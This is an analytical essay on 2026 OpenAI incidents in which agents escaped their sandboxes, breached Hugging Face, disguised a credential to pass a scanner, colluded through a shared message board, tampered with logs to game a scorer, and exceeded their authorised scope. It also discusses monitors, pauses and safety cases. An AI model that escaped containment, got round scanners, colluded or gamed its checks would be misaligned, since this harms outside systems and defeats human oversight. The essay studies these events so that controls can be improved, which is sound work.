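By then, OpenAI had withdrawn one model from its own employees. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model as a general-purpose one designed to work alone for very long periods. It often kept trying when a sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

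In one evaluation, the model had to improve the training of a small language model for a public competition. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. But the competition's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a way out of the sandbox, then posted its work.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. OpenAI couldn't take back the disclosure, even though opening a pull request looks easy to undo on an action list because anyone with the right access can close it. Developers should classify an action by who can see its result as well as by the command.

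In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential. The model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner and openly stated that this was the purpose. OpenAI concludes that checking actions one at a time isn't enough for such a model.

OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop it. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity, so it restored limited access.

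That low severity rating is open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. A severity rating should account for the damage a failed action could have done. The rating may still be fair if the machine held nothing important, but readers can't check this from OpenAI's description.

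The pause worked roughly as a staged deployment should. Few people had access, someone was monitoring the agent, and the company withdrew access when earlier tests turned out to have missed something. OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and reported no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. That same day, its security staff were discovering what other agents had done in an evaluation without such a monitor.

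### The Hugging Face intrusion

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also lacked the products' system prompts and automated reviewer. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

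The agents had no direct access to the internet. They could install software through an internal package service, which until early July many research workloads reached with the same shared credential. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a series of warnings in this service that began two months before the intrusion:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
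| 26 May | Agents in a training run got onto the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed disallowed internet access at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff investigated and advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The service failed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control | OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes |
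| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber-security evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents began to get out again, through a different flaw | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Another alert | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and stopped the evaluation |

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve datasets in Hugging Face's live systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines. They also got deep into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

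The agents cooperated through an improvised message board inside the package service, which they all shared. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used it, though each had its own sandbox and should have been isolated from the others. Because the agents could leave each other messages, OpenAI was running one large system of agents that nobody had assessed as a system.

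OpenAI and Greenblatt describe the agents' aim slightly differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. According to Greenblatt, they had found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, including by tampering with logs. Hiding the answers better would help against agents searching for solutions, but would do little against agents trying to get a cheat past the scoring program.

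### Isolation, other companies or the model

There are three alternatives to the explanation that OpenAI gave the test too little scrutiny. One is that the isolation was faulty. The package service had flaws that its maker, JFrog, didn't know about, and the agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face if the service had been secure. OpenAI has since replaced much of the setup. But the company had direct evidence by 5 July that agents could take over the service. It fixed the routes it knew of and resumed testing two days later, and the agents got out again within another day. The fix itself needed to be tested by having capable agents look for another way through.

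Mistakes by outsiders also made the attack easier. The agents used Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and a service that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the company's own platform wasn't breached. Developers have to expect exposed credentials on the internet, and an agent confined to its sandbox couldn't have exploited any of these mistakes.

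Amazon similarly blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, for a December 2025 outage at its cloud division that involved its coding agent Kiro. Even by that account, an agent had more access than anyone had meant to give it, as with the PocketOS token. Identifying who made the mistake doesn't determine how much testing an agent needs when it works with an engineer's access.

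There is fairly strong evidence for the third explanation, the models' behaviour. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to rebuild software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a good score, so the training reinforced this behaviour. The research model had also trained during the period when the message board and the route to the internet existed. In later experiments, using the product's system prompt and surrounding software reduced attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

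All this suggests that a better-behaved model might have stayed inside a faulty sandbox. It also makes the case for stricter treatment of tests stronger, because a test with the safeguards off removes one layer of protection and puts more weight on the rest. Let a be the chance that an agent tries to break out in a run, and f the chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of an escape is then

r = a × f

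Suppose a is 0.1% and f is 1% with the product's safeguards, so an escape happens in one run out of 100,000. If removing the safeguards raises a to 10%, the sandbox must fail only 0.01% of the time to keep the risk the same. These figures are invented, apart from the factor of 100. The real risk is probably higher than this calculation suggests, because the models most likely to try to escape may also be the best at it.

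### A test as a deployment with permissions

The intrusion therefore supports treating an evaluation or a training run as a deployment, with listed permissions, a tier and someone who approves it. Burugupalli and colleagues had already drawn a similar conclusion about tests that switch off safeguards. The May warnings show that it also applies to training, since the first escapes happened in training runs whose tasks had nothing to do with hacking, including one where the agent was only trying to get files for a spreadsheet.

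The tier assigned to the ExploitGym test would have depended on which permissions the assessor counted. According to the design, an agent could change things in a disposable sandbox, which would put it in tier 2 of the four-tier table used earlier. But the agent could also use a package service that many other workloads shared and that was connected to the rest of the research network, which would put it in tier 4, the highest. An assessor who relied on the design document would have assigned tier 2 and left the test unchanged.

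A tier would have been more useful on 27 June. The staff on call that day correctly traced the scanning to the evaluation, saw that agents were using the package service to get further into the network, and let the run continue. With a written rule that any such movement ends the run, they wouldn't have had to judge it in the moment. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings.

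Nobody can show that a tier would have changed the outcome. OpenAI already considered these evaluations dangerous enough to isolate, and an organisation that misjudges its isolation may misjudge its tier for the same reason. But classifying agents by the systems they can reach does at least raise questions that the original setup left open, such as whether 1,200 agents should be able to write to the same service.

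Developers who treat every test as a deployment, and require tests before every deployment, can start with checks that don't involve the new model. Otherwise they could never begin. Engineers can try the credentials themselves, or have an older, better understood model attack the sandbox. They can then use early versions of the new model and compare each with the last. OpenAI now recommends a similar approach, in which versions from its training runs attack the sandbox after a safety analysis.

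Stricter isolation makes agents harder to train for real work, because they can't install software or look anything up. OpenAI had allowed package downloads for that reason, but has now decided that frontier models should train with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October 2026, describes an offline replacement. The post says that agents OpenAI set to attack its new defences found, among other things, ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. These findings are a reason not to rely on any sandbox alone.

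According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed a related failure in July 2026, in which its models broke into three organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. The setup seems to have been faulty from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find their way out. A bank is more likely to make Anthropic's kind of mistake, for example by leaving a live payment address in a copy of its system. The remedy in both cases is to check what the test agent can reach before starting it.

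### The September pause

During a training run in September, an OpenAI model used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. OpenAI's new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, OpenAI had needed more than a week to learn that its agents had escaped.

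This is better evidence than the replay of the July incident that OpenAI also reported, because engineers had built the monitor with that incident in mind, while the September one was new. In the replay, the same system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Containment had improved more slowly than monitoring. September was the second time in three months that a model in OpenAI's research systems had got onto the internet, and it happened after the company had strengthened its isolation.

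OpenAI then paused training of its newest models, along with other evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an escape on 20 September. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, links it to a growing number of reports that agents had gained access to sensitive areas. Both may have contributed.

The pause was an unusually clear decision about permissions, because OpenAI took away almost every action class at once and left the model's abilities unchanged. A model without tools can still write something harmful, but it can't reach another system by itself. The platform-wide switch described earlier would let a bank do the same on a small scale. In November OpenAI announced a product for this purpose, Control Room, which its *Safety* news page lists as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

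### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in a November post that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

This decision depended on whether the model would stay within its permissions, whereas most earlier decisions under the Preparedness Framework started from what a model could do. OpenAI treated staying in scope as a floor, in the sense used for the bank agent, so better performance elsewhere couldn't offset a failure to meet it. This is the most direct example so far of a developer delaying a flagship model because of the fault that privilege tiers are meant to contain.

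The case also shows that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. On 1 September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, particularly in respecting its authorised scope. Four weeks later, news emerged that the model's successor fell short on this.

Outsiders can't tell how strict OpenAI's minimum standard was, because the company hasn't published the failure rate that led to the decision or the rate it would accept. A model that occasionally exceeds its instructions could be tolerable in a tool that drafts emails but unacceptable in one that sends wire transfers, so a developer's decision to release a model can't settle whether it is acceptable for every customer.

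### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before they start or continue any large run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents safety cases as the ideal to work towards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

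A safety case, unlike a checklist, has to connect the evidence to a claim. For the bank agent, the claim might be that the agent can't lose more than $1,000 a day. The argument would be that the payment system enforces the limit and no other credential can move money. A reviewer can challenge each step, for example by looking for a second credential.

OpenAI wants the argument for a training run to cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors detect what gets through. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

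1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A colleague outside the team's argument writes a dissenting report, which looks for gaps and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
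5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

Leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish the findings.

The dissenting report and the individual veto are the strongest parts, because neither requires a majority to slow down a profitable project. The invalidation rule serves the same purpose for training as Hsu and colleagues' list does for a deployed agent. Under this rule, the discovery on 5 July that agents controlled the package service would have invalidated the argument for every run that used the service.

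The automatic pause would have done less, because people did respond to the alert on 27 June and chose to continue. A stricter rule in OpenAI's August report addresses that mistake. When a severe alert pages the responsible teams, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so under this rule the run should have stopped, provided the system had rated the alert severe enough to page anyone.

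The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The intrusion happened in an evaluation, so a safety case for the research model's training might have addressed the escapes in May without covering ExploitGym. The stage reviews that OpenAI described in November may close this gap, since they also apply to testing.

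OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. An engineer can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but nobody can derive from a model's training how it will act in future tasks. The part about the sandbox can come closest to an engineering argument, while the part about the model's intentions will rest on tests, which have statistical limits.

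### Rules that companies write for themselves

Every person with a veto under the proposal works for OpenAI, and each has some reason to want the run to go ahead. The company also gives a committee of its foundation's board access to the safety cases, but that committee, though further removed, is not an outside body. In a policy paper, OpenAI acknowledges that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules, and it asks for public standards and independent verification instead. The measures OpenAI wants from Congress include testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

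*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, broadly welcomes the plan and quotes a passage under which the government's testing body would evaluate the most capable models but have no power to approve or block their deployment. A slow or ill-informed regulator with that power could delay a model that defenders need, but without it the public would depend on the developer to act on a bad result.

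Critics also doubt whether companies can investigate themselves. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices looking into the July incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators had more access than outsiders usually get, but one critic objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The critic asked for the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators have. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also pointed to matters that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

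METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, which training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI has publicly answered most of these questions about the Hugging Face incident, but the only outside check was brief.

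Developers can also change self-imposed rules when the rules become inconvenient or turn out to be wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in August. In this case the company made its practice stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the intrusion and the early results for Astra had added urgency to the company's work on safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI would be just as free to relax those safeguards later, perhaps under pressure from a competitor.

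OpenAI's latest proposal tries to deal with that pressure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, the company wants laboratories to agree on limits and to show that their safeguards work before they exceed each one. A developer that paused would then know that its rivals faced the same requirement. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass.
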